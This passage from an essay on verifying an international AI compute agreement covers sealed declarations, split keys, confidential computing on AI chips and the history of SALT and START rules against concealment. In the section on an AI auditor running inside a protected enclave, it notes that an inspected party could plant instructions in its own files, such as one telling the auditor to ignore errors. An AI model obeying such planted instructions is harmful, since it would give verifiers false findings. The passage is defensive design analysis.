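That is uncomfortably high, but under direct exchange the rival is certain to get the same data on the first day. Disclosing to the agency is therefore safer than disclosing to the rival, though not declaring at all is safer still if a state has that option. For small countries, a well-known central archive could be worse than direct exchange with a few neighbors, because their data might otherwise be held in a ministry that nobody bothers to attack.

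Daley objects that "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture", and the sensible response is to give the inspector less data that could be stolen. Baker and colleagues consider declarations about who owns chips less sensitive than declarations about how the owners use them. The parties could therefore exchange lists of large sites directly, since satellites can see most of them, and send the agency only the records of use. The agency could read the most sensitive records at the site and take away only a short finding. It could delete routine records after a year, so that a thief would get one year's history instead of ten. It could split whatever it had to keep longer among several custodians, so that a break-in at one office would reveal nothing useful.

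## Sealed declarations and checks that reveal only the answer

A party can commit itself to a complete declaration without giving it to anyone, even a neutral body. It writes the full list, generates a short code that fixes the contents (a cryptographic commitment), and hands over only the code. It later opens individual entries when the agreement calls for them. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) developed such a scheme for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a full list of weapons and sites at the start of talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a target map if the talks failed. Under the escrow, any entries still unopened when talks collapse stay secret, a protection the START lists did not offer.

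### Sealing a list of compute sites

Suppose a party has four compute sites. For each one it writes an entry with the location and the number of chips, adds a fresh random number, and computes the hash of the two together. It then hashes the results in pairs until one code is left:

H₄ = hash(random number, entry 4)

H₃₄ = hash(H₃, H₄)

top code = hash(H₁₂, H₃₄)

The party hands over the 32-byte top code. To open site 4 later, it supplies entry 4, that entry's random number, H₃ and H₁₂. The verifier repeats the last three steps and compares the result with the top code. If they match, the entry was on the list from the beginning, because changing even one chip count would have changed the code.

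The verifier now also holds H₃, the hash of a site that is still secret. A country the size of the United States or China contains about a billion squares of 100 by 100 meters, and a good graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second. Without the random number, the verifier could hash "compute site in square 1", "compute site in square 2" and so on, and find site 3 in about a second. If the entry also included chip details, with 100 plausible chip counts and 50 chip types, the search would still take only about an hour and a half. A 32-byte random number has about 10^77 possible values, so including one in the entry makes the search infeasible.

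Philippe and colleagues add several refinements. Each entry also includes a random number from an outsider, such as the inspectors, which proves that the declaring party sealed the list after receiving the number. An entry can have two layers, so that the party first reveals that a site exists and reveals its inventory only before an inspection. For a compute site, the inner layer could hold the chip counts and the tenants' names. If the two sides distrust each other's hash formulas, they can combine one chosen by each, and the seal holds as long as either formula is sound. When the party renews its declaration, it signs the new code and the previous one together, so it cannot later change the record of its past declarations.

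### Testing a site found by satellite

With a simple list, a party can prove that a site is on it, but can't prove that a site isn't on it without opening the whole list. Philippe and colleagues solve this by giving every square on the map its own place in the structure, even if it is empty. Their grid for North Korea has 151,200 points for an expected 100 to 200 sites. Empty squares need random numbers too, because otherwise they would all have the same hash and the verifier would recognize them. A grid with a billion squares would need 30 layers of hashing, and opening one square would take less than a kilobyte of hashes. The random numbers would take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

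Suppose a satellite photographs an unfamiliar building with rows of cooling units. The verifier names the square, and the party opens the entry for it. If the entry describes a compute site, inspectors can check the details on a later visit. If the entry is empty, the party has to let inspectors in to show that the building is something else. Since each square has only one entry, the party can't seal two versions of the same site, one listing 20,000 chips and one listing 60,000, and open whichever suits it.

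When the verifier asks about a square, it reveals what its satellites have noticed. The inspected party risks a speculative search, since a verifier with unlimited questions could ask about every square next to a large substation. The agreement would need a yearly limit on questions and a rule for campuses that cover dozens of squares.

Sealing alone cannot reveal an undeclared site, because an incomplete list produces a code that works just as well as a complete one. Suppose a sealed list has 140 sites and ten of the entries are false. Inspectors who open and check 20 entries at random have about an 80% chance of finding at least one false entry. If the party instead left ten sites off the list, inspectors could open all 140 entries and find nothing wrong. The seal helps only after satellites, sales records or an informant have pointed to a missing site, because it prevents the party from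 adding the site to the list and claiming that it was always there.

UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) proposes a similar combination for missile silos. A state would seal a declaration, let a public random number generator choose some silos, and show by satellite that they are empty. This could work even without a treaty partner. A satellite can't count chips, so an AI version would still need inspectors.

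A party may also want to prove something about its entries without opening any. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that combines sealed records with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. A party might similarly prove that the chip counts on its sealed list add up to less than the treaty's cap. The calculation is very small by the standards of modern proofs, but it proves only that the declared total is below the cap.

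Sealing is most useful for the addresses of small clusters and the names of tenants, which public maps don't already show.

### Five custodians, any three of whom can open the list

A government can refuse to open its sealed entries, or lose them in a war. As a backup, it could encrypt the whole list, random numbers included, and split the key among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it. The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve:

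f(x) = key + ax + bx²

The party picks a and b at random and gives the first custodian f(1), the second f(2), and so on. If the key is 7, a is 3 and b is 2, the five shares are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three of these points determine the curve, and the curve's value at zero is the key. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

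Suppose each custodian has an independent 2% chance of a breach every year. Over ten years, the chance that a given custodian suffers one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If p is the chance that one custodian loses its share, the chance that at least three of the five do is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key within ten years |
|---|---|
| One custodian holds the whole key | 18% |
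| Five custodians keep the same shares throughout | 4.6% |
| Five custodians get new shares every year | 0.08% |

Renewing the shares means drawing a new curve through the same key and destroying the old shares. A thief who steals one share in 2027 and two in 2029 then has points from different curves, which can't be combined to recover the key.

These figures depend heavily on the breaches being independent. If all five custodians keep their shares in the same model of security device, and there is a 1% chance each year that a thief finds and uses a flaw in it, the thief has a 9.6% chance of getting the key within ten years. That is more than 100 times the figure in the last row. A single contractor who maintains all five systems would be a similar weakness, as would the computer that created the key. The custodians should therefore use different equipment, software and staff. No three of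 them should answer to the same government or its allies, because any three custodians can agree to open the list.

The party might have encrypted a false list, so the custodians should occasionally decrypt a few random entries and compare them with the seal. If each entry had its own key, they could do this, or investigate one site, without decrypting the rest.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

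Sealing controls when a verifier sees the data, but some questions can be answered without the verifier ever seeing it. Weapons scientists have worked for decades on how to do this. An inspector who watches a state dismantle a warhead wants to confirm that the warhead is real. But *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains that the inspector must not learn what materials it contains or how much of each, partly because many experts think the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing this.

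An information barrier puts a closed electronic box between the radiation detector and the inspector. The box analyzes the full measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host and the inspector distrust the box for the same reasons they distrust a sensor left in a data hall. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) suggests collecting less data. Its design counts neutrons only within set time windows, never records a full spectrum, and omits the digital equipment that could store one.

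Researchers at MIT have developed a method that relies on physics to hide a warhead's design during an inspection. The host places a foil of secret composition behind the warhead, and the inspector sees only how much radiation passes through both. In a simplified example with a million particles, a count of 12,000 could mean that the warhead let through 2% and the foil 60% of that, or that the warhead let through 4% and the foil 30% of that, so the count doesn't reveal the design. But if a warhead known to be real gives the same count with the same foil, the two objects probably match. The inspector still has to be sure that the first warhead is real, for example by choosing it at random from missiles in service.

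*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a much simpler instrument, a detector used under the 1987 missile treaty to distinguish missile types by their neutrons. The paper objects that experts have no comparable way to measure in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This objection is fair for questions about what a model might do, but it has less force for questions with definite numerical answers, such as how many chips a site has or how many operations a training run used.

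### What a mathematical proof can hide

A lab could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the declared program on the declared model without revealing either, but proving every step of a large model's work takes far too much computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that needs less computing, in which the developer seals the values inside the network and opens a few that the verifier picks. This produces a proof much faster than a leading older method does, but the verifier sees the opened values, so the check is not yet zero-knowledge. A cheater might also exploit the rounding errors that chips make when they calculate at low precision.

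Even a proof that reveals only its answer can't hide everything about the service being checked. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for checking commercial AI services, lists what an outsider would still see, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its answers and when the company updates the model. Update dates could help a rival estimate how fast a lab is progressing, which is the kind of inference Daley worries about.

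Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that no general zero-knowledge method exists for checks that depend on an outside judgment or measurement. One of their examples is a company that wants to prove a secret molecule works. The proof depends on a laboratory test, and anyone who can order the test must submit the molecule. For the same reason, an AI lab can't count on a general method for proving that biologists found its model's answers harmless while keeping those answers secret from everyone.

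The problem goes away if the outside expert signs each judgment with a digital signature that nobody can forge. The lab can then prove that it has valid signatures for the right answers without showing the verifier the answers. Chiesa and colleagues note that the signer still sees the questions and has to be honest, so the parties would need a few experts that both trust.

### Protected computing on AI chips

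Confidential computing is faster than proof because it relies on hardware. A chip runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip then signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the program. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) reports that this protection has spread from ordinary processors to AI chips such as the H100, and that companies use it to keep customers' prompts private from the service provider. It also warns that the outputs may reveal more than anyone intended.

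*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the attestation is evidence that certain code ran, not that the code withheld the right information. Timing and power use can still reveal what the machine is doing.

Both sides can at least read the code before it runs. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the participants inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. Unlike a human inspector, a program can delete everything except the answer.

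*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies the idea to secret software. A protected chip checks the software and releases a verdict, along with hashes that tie the verdict to the exact files. But a developer could run many audits and present only the favorable ones. A treaty could prevent this by requiring the developer to number and report every audit, including failures.

Fixed programs are poor at open questions such as whether some code does what its documentation claims. Rowstron (2026) therefore puts an AI model in the protected area as an auditor in *Agentic Witnessing*. The auditor reads the secret files and may answer the verifier only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". In a test on the code behind 21 computer science papers, it could tell the right code from the wrong code.

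An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that nobody could extract a 256-bit encryption key this way. That is true of a single session, but four sessions could leak 320 bits, so a treaty would have to cap the total across sessions.

The inspected party can also cheat by hiding instructions to the auditor in its own files, such as an instruction to ignore errors. Rowstron's design cannot prevent this and relies on a tamper-evident log that would expose the trick afterwards. But only the inspected party can read the full log. A court could order a company to hand it over, but a treaty partner would have to persuade a government to.

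Caps like this are a start on measuring leakage. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that the work does not show a whole inspection system could withstand a state.

### A data center that both sides have checked

A lab controls the chips in its own building, so a rival has little reason to trust them. Harack and colleagues would therefore add simple verification hardware to the lab's data center and do the sensitive analysis in the jointly inspected center they propose for a neutral country.

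Suppose the center checks a run of 10^25 operations by repeating parts of it. The lab has divided the run into 10,000 segments and sealed a fingerprint of the weights after each one. If 1% of the segments are false, repeating 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one. That takes 3 × 10^23 operations, or about nine days on 1,000 chips at the speed assumed for the hypothetical compute site. But to repeat a segment, the center needs the weights from the start of it. For a one-terabyte model, the lab would have to send the center 300 terabytes of weights for 300 yes-or-no checks.

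Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-center computing today, but that it would be possible after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train a model across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. Their conclusion is still a forecast about equipment that engineers have not yet built or tested against attack.

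*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, describes a design intended for quick adoption in existing data centers. The design controls where information can move, so the parties don't need a chip that both of them trust. For now, it relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring, but it would use zero-knowledge proofs instead if they became practical.

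Shih and colleagues cover the same range of options in their November 2026 paper, and start by turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. The options fit roughly into their three approaches: oversight (inspectors), proof (zero-knowledge proofs), and infrastructure (a jointly checked data center). They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and they discuss how the United States and China could develop them in a way both trust. If engineers from both countries help build a device, neither government has to rely on the other's account of how it works.

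### What hardware faults would undo

| Method | State in late 2026 | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed list | Usable now | Predictable random numbers would expose the entries |
| Split key | Usable now | A flaw in equipment that several custodians share |
| Protected computing on AI chips | On sale, but not proven against a state that owns the chips | Someone extracts a chip's signing key |
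| Zero-knowledge proof of a full training run | Too costly for the largest models | A flaw in the proof software |
| Jointly checked data center | Not built | A hidden circuit that inspectors miss |

A hardware fault can break a seal's secrecy while leaving the declaration binding. If a faulty random number generator could produce only about four billion different numbers, the 100,000 chips at the hypothetical compute site could try each one with every square in the country in about 12 hours, at a billion hashes per chip per second. The verifier would learn where the secret sites were, but the party still couldn't change its list. To guard against this, the party could combine random numbers from several independent machines.

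A flaw in a protected chip can make false reports look genuine. Anyone who extracts the signing key can certify that the chip ran a permitted program when it was training a banned model. The owner keeps the chip in its own building for years and can attack it with laboratory equipment. If the flaw is in the design, every chip with that design is suspect, and so are its past reports, because nobody can tell when the owner first used the flaw. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around both the chip-based checks and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. They list several unsolved problems, including how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

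An agreement that relied on protected chips would therefore need a fallback in case someone later found a flaw in them. It could require labs to keep sealed records of their training runs for several years, so that a jointly checked data center could rerun samples of the training if that happened. Until the parties had replaced the chips, inspectors could visit more often and interview more staff.

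## Where legitimate security ends and prohibited concealment begins

An anti-concealment obligation has to separate legitimate security from prohibited concealment. An agreement might let a lab seal its list of sites, cover its control panels and keep inspectors away from a rack holding model weights, but it would not let the lab disguise a cooling plant from satellites. American and Soviet negotiators changed the wording of their own obligation several times while trying to make this distinction.

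### The wording from 1972 to 2010

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. Article V, as given in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, barred each side from using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means of compliance" with the agreement's terms.

Nearly every word of this narrows the promise. "Deliberate" excludes accidents. "Impede" requires that a measure make verification harder, though not necessarily impossible. "By national technical means" limits the ban to concealment from satellites and other remote monitoring, so locking a door against an inspector would not violate it. "Of compliance" limits it to facts that the agreement regulates, which left both sides free to hide how their missiles steered. A second sentence exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion,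 or overhaul practices", so a country that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

The word "deliberate" was ambiguous because anyone who puts a roof over a missile silo does so deliberately, whatever the reason. The two countries tried to resolve this in SALT II, which they signed in June 1979 but which never entered into force. Its text, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, banned measures that a party took "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". A party's purpose therefore decided most cases. If a party impeded verification unintentionally, the two sides would discuss it in their joint commission.

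SALT II made one exception to the rule about purpose. It banned shelters over missile silos if the shelters impeded verification, even when a party built them only to keep out the rain.

START I dropped the word "deliberate" in 1991. Article IX, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, bans any concealment measures that impede verification by national technical means. It explicitly covers test ranges, where neither side could hide a missile or disguise which launcher had fired it. But it exempts "cover or concealment practices at ICBM [intercontinental ballistic missile] bases and deployment areas" and environmental shelters for the weapons. New START kept the rule and most of these exceptions in 2010.

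Under the START wording, whether a practice is prohibited depends on its effect, and negotiators allow for legitimate purposes by naming exceptions. The article doesn't explain why bases got an exception and test ranges did not. It was probably because each side could also count the missiles at a base through inspections, serial numbers and open displays, whereas a flight test lasts half an hour and nobody can inspect it afterwards.

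The rules on telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios home during a test, changed in the same direction. SALT II let each side encrypt telemetry unless doing so was a deliberate denial of information that impeded verification. A verifier would have had trouble applying that rule because it could not read the encrypted data to see whether they mattered. START I instead required each side to broadcast all telemetry unencrypted and hand over the tapes, except that on up to eleven test flights a year a side could encrypt the data or store them in a capsule. A flight on which it did both counted as two. A quota like this lets a party keep some data secret without having to explain why.

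### The shelters over the Minuteman silos

The best-documented dispute over the 1972 wording concerned the shelters that American crews put over missile silos. Between 1962 and 1972, crews working on Minuteman silos used shelters of about 28 or 65 square meters to keep out the weather. In 1973 they began strengthening the silos and switched to prefabricated shelters of about 250 square meters. Four to twelve of these stood at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks. The figures come from a State Department report reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

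The Soviet Union complained that the shelters could amount to deliberate concealment and demanded that the United States stop using them. The United States answered that it used them only because of the weather. It could also have pointed to the exception for current practices, but that argument would have been weak because the shelters were nearly four times the size of the largest old ones.

Twelve shelters covered only about 1% of America's 1,054 missile launchers. Satellites could photograph each silo before and after the work, but not what the crews did in between.

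The complaint went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private in Geneva. The commission consisted of an American and a Soviet commissioner and their staffs, so it had no neutral member to settle disputes. In early 1977 both governments confirmed that neither should use silo shelters that impeded verification. The United States then cut the size of its shelters by almost half, but they were still about twice as large as the biggest ones from before 1973. The Soviet side said that the smaller shelters still impeded verification, and the United States replied that it had done enough.

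The dispute ended in the SALT II negotiations instead. The treaty would separately limit missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which the Minuteman III had and the Minuteman II did not. In November 1978 the Soviet side said that it could not tell the two missiles' silos apart and that the shelters made this harder. The United States still insisted that the shelters were harmless, but it offered to give them up and stopped using them in May 1979. The treaty signed a month later banned such shelters.

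The two governments never agreed on what the Americans had intended, and they could settle the dispute only because they stopped arguing about purpose and dealt with the shelters' effect. The same shelters also became more objectionable once verifiers needed to do more than count silos. Covering a silo for a few weeks does little to hinder a count, but it does more harm when the verifier needs to know which missile went into the silo during that time.

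The State Department was trying to win the Senate's approval for SALT II, so it had a motive to present old disputes as solved. But its account of this dispute is not favorable to the United States. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told the same committee that only one of the five Soviet complaints, the one about the shelters, was real and legitimate.

The United States made a very similar complaint. In early 1977 it saw a large net over a Soviet test silo that workers were converting, and objected that the net could hide an increase in the silo's dimensions, which the two sides had agreed to limit. The Soviet side denied that the agreement applied to the net, but then removed it.

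### Five questions, in order

These cases suggest a test for judging security measures under an AI agreement. An assessor would answer the following questions in order, stopping as soon as one settles the matter.

1. Does the measure hide a fact that the verifier is entitled to check, or only detail within that fact? If it hides only detail, it is legitimate security.
2. If it hides the fact, does the verifier have another way to establish it in time to matter? If so, the party may keep the measure as long as that other way stays open.
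3. If there is no other way, did the party announce the measure before using it? An announced measure may stay while the two sides look for a solution. A party that didn't announce it should suspend it in the meantime.
4. Can the party lift the measure on request, or supply other evidence that is just as good? If it can and does, there is no breach.
5. If the two sides still disagree, who has to prove what? The verifier should have to name the fact that it can no longer establish. The party should then have to establish it.

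The first question depends entirely on what the agreement limits, as the shelters showed. So no one can say which secrets are lawful until negotiators write down which facts will be checked.

Announcing a measure does not by itself make it lawful. Graybeal warned the senators that "silence does not mean agreement" when one side makes a statement and the other does not reply. A lab that announced its new walls and received no reply could still face a complaint later.

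The rule on proof differs from what happened under the 1972 agreement. In 1973 the United States discovered Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. The Soviet Union said they were launch control centers. The United States kept collecting intelligence and closed the matter only in early 1977, when it was satisfied that this was true. The Soviet Union had no deadline for proving its claim. Silos stay in place over four years, but the hypothetical compute site could finish hundreds of large training runs in that time.

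The verifier should not have to reveal how it noticed that something was missing. Graybeal thought Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating, and a verifier that had to explain every complaint would soon lose that deterrent.

Intent matters mainly in deciding the consequences. A party that blocked the verifier's view by mistake should correct the mistake. If it did so to hide a violation, the other parties have reason to doubt everything else it declared. Knowingly making a false statement to the verifier should be a breach even if it deceives nobody.

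### Seven measures a lab might take

The table applies the test to measures a lab might take for ordinary security reasons. It assumes an agreement that limits chips and training runs and allows inspections.

| Measure | What the verifier cannot see | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Fences and windowless walls | The inside of a building whose size and power supply remain visible | Legitimate |
| Permits under another company's name | The real owner, if it relies on public records | Legitimate if the declaration names the owner |
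| Classified floor plans | Which halls hold chips | Legitimate if inspectors can read the plans on site or walk through the halls |
| Pseudonymous staff | Names | Legitimate if each person keeps the same number and inspectors can interview them |
| An unlisted copy of the weights | One copy of a model | Depends on whether the agreement covers copies |
| False sites | Which buildings are real | Prohibited if declared as real; otherwise legitimate if the party tells the verifier the truth when asked |
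| Refusal of entry | Everything that only a visit could show | A breach unless the party offers equally good evidence |

Permits raise the question of which sources of information an anti-concealment obligation protects. At the 1979 hearing, the committee's chairman, Frank Church, asked how the Soviets could check that 177 abandoned American missile launchers were out of use. Graybeal answered that besides using satellites, they could read the county records or drive up and look. Robert Buchheim, the commissioner at the time, agreed but said the Soviets would never admit that the treaties allowed "verification by means of looking at Time magazine" and would insist on national technical means.

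On that strict view, a misleading name in a county file does not impede anything the treaty protects. Wasil and colleagues' broader definition, which includes records and tips, might lead to the opposite conclusion. An agreement can avoid this dispute by requiring the party to tell the verifier the truth in its declaration and leaving the public file to local law. Developers often have commercial reasons to buy land through an unfamiliar company, since the seller may charge a famous one more.

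An unlisted copy of the weights breaks no rule if the agreement limits only chips. If the agreement requires a register of copies, leaving one out makes the declaration false and hides what the verifier wants to check. The lab may still have a good reason to hide where a backup is, and it could list the copy and put the location in a sealed entry.

False sites are a familiar problem, because armies have long built decoys. SALT II distinguished between fooling an enemy's weapons and fooling a treaty partner. It banned concealment but allowed both sides to test penetration aids, the decoys and other devices that help a missile get past defenses. By the same reasoning, a lab could leave a fake weight file on a server to trap thieves, but it could not declare that an empty hall was in use, for example to account for several thousand missing chips.

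Refusing entry to inspectors belongs under the rules on inspection rather than the ban on concealment, because it doesn't interfere with satellite monitoring. A short delay for a fire alarm is different from a refusal, and managed access lets the host protect what is in a room while still admitting inspectors. Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s shows that a refusal is weak evidence of what a site contains. The agreement can still treat refusal as a breach, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a host was worried about security or hiding a violation.

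### Radio shielding and power conditioning

Shielding is harder to classify because SL5 requires it, yet a verifier has reason to object to it. Thiergart and colleagues would require radio shielding and power conditioning for every room that holds the closed network, and the racks in the weight enclaves would also have their own shielded enclosures. These requirements follow TEMPEST, the US government's rules against electronic leakage.

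Every computer gives off faint radio waves, and the current it draws changes with its workload. A spy who records either from nearby may be able to reconstruct some of what the machine is processing, such as an encryption key. Shielded walls keep the radio waves in. Power conditioning puts filters and stored energy between the machines and the grid, so the current drawn from the grid no longer follows every change in their workload.

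A verifier might want to use the same leaks. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring chips by finding out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones, and rapid changes in power use might help show which. The table sorts the signals that someone outside a large site might be able to measure.

| Signal | What it could show | After shielding and conditioning |
|---|---|---|
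| Buildings, cooling units, substation | The site's capacity | Unchanged |
| Heat | Roughly how hard the site is working | Unchanged |
| Electricity use per hour or day | Roughly how many chips are busy | Unchanged |
| Changes in power within seconds | Possibly whether the chips are training | Mostly lost |
| Radio waves from the machines | Possibly what kind of work they do | Lost |
| Phones and other wireless devices in the halls | How many people are inside | Lost, because the rooms ban them |

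The first three survive conditioning because it cannot make energy disappear. If the hypothetical compute site uses 150 megawatts, it has to draw that power from somewhere and get rid of the same amount of heat, or the chips will overheat within minutes. Stored energy can only shift when the site draws power, and not by much. Smoothing out a 50-megawatt swing that lasts five seconds takes about 70 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity of an electric car battery. Covering an extra 50 megawatts for a three-day training run would take 3,600 megawatt-hours, which would require one of the largest battery stations in the world, easily visible by satellite.

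Shielding doesn't remove the signals that reveal a site's existence and size. For example, Scher and colleagues list power monitoring among the ways to locate chips, and this monitoring can rely on total consumption, which shielding doesn't affect.

A verifier who can't see rapid changes in power draw loses some evidence, though probably not much. In a big training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their power draw can rise and fall every few seconds. Chips that answer customers' questions usually produce a less regular pattern. A verifier might be able to tell the two apart with a sensor on the local grid if the operator isn't trying to hide anything. But Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings constrain hidden computing only weakly, so the verifier could not have relied on this signal as proof.

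Power smoothing is also weak evidence of a lab's motives. Large, regular swings can disturb the grid, so operators have reason to smooth them regardless of SL5. Asking labs under an agreement whether they installed the equipment "deliberately to hinder" verification would therefore be useless, since they could truthfully say they did not.

The radio signal that reaches a satellite 500 kilometers up is 2.5 billion times weaker than the signal that reaches a receiver ten meters from the machines, because the satellite is 50,000 times as far away. The emissions of 100,000 chips also overlap. Intelligence agencies do not publish what their satellites can pick up, but it seems unlikely that they could learn anything useful about one hall's work from orbit, even if the hall had no shield.

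Someone in a van across the road would have a much better chance. The shield is meant to stop that person, and an agreement has little reason to protect them. START I protected national technical means only when a party used them consistently with international law, and sending agents into another country to eavesdrop is hard to count as such a use.

Shielding at a large, declared site therefore passes the first question of the test as far as chip counts and site size are concerned. It does remove a weak source of evidence about the kind of work the chips do, so the verifier needs another. Meters and inspectors inside the building can provide better evidence than a sensor on the grid.

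The lab can easily give notice of its shielding. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include it during construction, so the lab could tell the verifier about it years before the first chip arrives. Lifting the shielding on request is harder because the lab can't temporarily remove a wall. The lab could bypass the power conditioning for an hour, but it would choose what to run during that hour, so the verifier would learn very little. Any spy on the power line could also listen during that time.

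Substitute evidence works better here. The parties could install a jointly sealed meter on the machines' side of the conditioning equipment that reports an hourly total for each rack. It might also give a yes or no on whether the pattern looked like training. Engineers would first have to test how easily an operator could fool the meter. The meter would be inside the shield, and a short report on paper or through an approved channel would not weaken the protection against spies.

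The 1972 exception for current practices would be a poor model because no lab has reached SL5. If an agreement copied it, a lab that shielded its halls two years later would be in the same position as the Americans with their larger shelters. The exception would also reward anyone who rushed to shield buildings before signing. An exception that names shielding, as START I named environmental shelters, would avoid both problems.

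The exception should also apply only at declared sites. Satellites are of little use for finding a cluster of 1,000 chips, so signals detectable at close range are among the few clues available, and shielding blocks them. START I likewise allowed cover at bases and deployment areas that the parties had declared. At an undeclared site, the breach would be the failure to declare the chips rather than the shielding itself, since hospitals also shield their MRI rooms.

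An agreement should treat a closed network the same way as a shield. Under the broad definition of national technical means in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a rival could complain about either. The agreement should explicitly exclude defending a computer against intrusion from prohibited concealment. Otherwise, parties would have a treaty duty to leave their computers open to hacking, which would help thieves as much as verifiers.

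### A sample clause

The following clause is invented. It uses START I's rule of judging a measure by its effect and adds the duties from the test above. The annex would list the facts to be checked, such as the number of chips in each hall and the hours they were used for training.

An agreement could ban any concealment measure that impedes verification of the facts listed in its annex, whatever the measure's purpose. A party could still protect weights, people and buildings at a declared site against theft or attack, provided it gave 60 days' notice of each type of measure and the verifier could still establish every fact in the annex. If the verifier named a fact it could no longer establish, the party would have 48 hours to lift the measure or offer substitute evidence that established the fact equally well. The verifier would not have to reveal its sources, and the party would not have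 to reveal its weights, their position within a site, or the design of its defenses. A party that neither lifted the measure nor offered such evidence in time would be in breach, whatever its intent. Knowingly giving the verifier false information would be a breach in every case.

A suspicious verifier would object first to the notice rule, because a party could announce every type of measure it can think of on the day the agreement starts, making the notices uninformative. The clause should require a separate notice for each site, stating which facts in the annex the measure affects.

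The verifier would also point out that 48 hours is most of a three-day training run. A party could finish the run, lift the measure and show inspectors an idle hall. Substitute evidence therefore has to cover the whole period since the verifier last established the fact, which means the meters must already be recording when the complaint arrives.

The most serious loophole is that several permitted measures can add up to a prohibited one. Suppose the verifier has three independent ways to detect a violation, each with a 50% chance of success, giving a combined chance of 87.5%. The party closes one, which reduces the chance to 75%, and then another, which reduces it to 50%. Each time, it points out that the verifier still has another way to detect a violation.

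In 1974 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was hiding more and more of its work on strategic weapons. None of this concealment prevented verification, but the United States objected to the overall pattern because it could do so if it kept growing. By early 1975 the growth had apparently stopped. The clause should similarly require the parties to judge all the measures at a site together, and the annex could set a minimum chance of detection that the combined measures must preserve.

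A lab's security chief would have different objections. The verifier does not have to reveal its sources, so it can claim to have lost a signal it never had. It could complain every week and collect a lot of substitute evidence about the lab. A yearly limit on complaints would help, as would a rule that evidence that settled one complaint also settles later complaints about the same fact.

The notices could help a state attacker. If a lab reports extra shielding for one room, that room probably holds something worth stealing. The lab should be able to give notice for a whole site without saying which rooms have which protection. A lab that discovers an intruder also cannot wait 60 days to add protection, so the clause needs an exception for emergencies. The lab would report the new measure at once, and permission to use it would expire after a few weeks unless the lab gave ordinary notice.

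Lawyers on both sides might ask for a definition of "concealment measures". But Graybeal told the senators that precise limits can invite the other side to "design around the limitations", and that the United States had been smart to leave the term fairly open. The sample clause also leaves the measures open, but it uses a closed list of facts. If that list were open, a verifier could demand nearly anything and call the refusal concealment.

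The words "equally well" remain the weakest part, because the two sides will disagree about them. The United States thought that shelters of half the size were good enough, the Soviet Union did not, and their commission had no way to decide. They settled the dispute two years later only because both wanted a larger treaty. An AI agreement could set a default for such a deadlock, for example that inspectors may visit the disputed hall every week until the two sides agree. The lab would then have a reason to offer better evidence, and the verifier could keep checking in the meantime.
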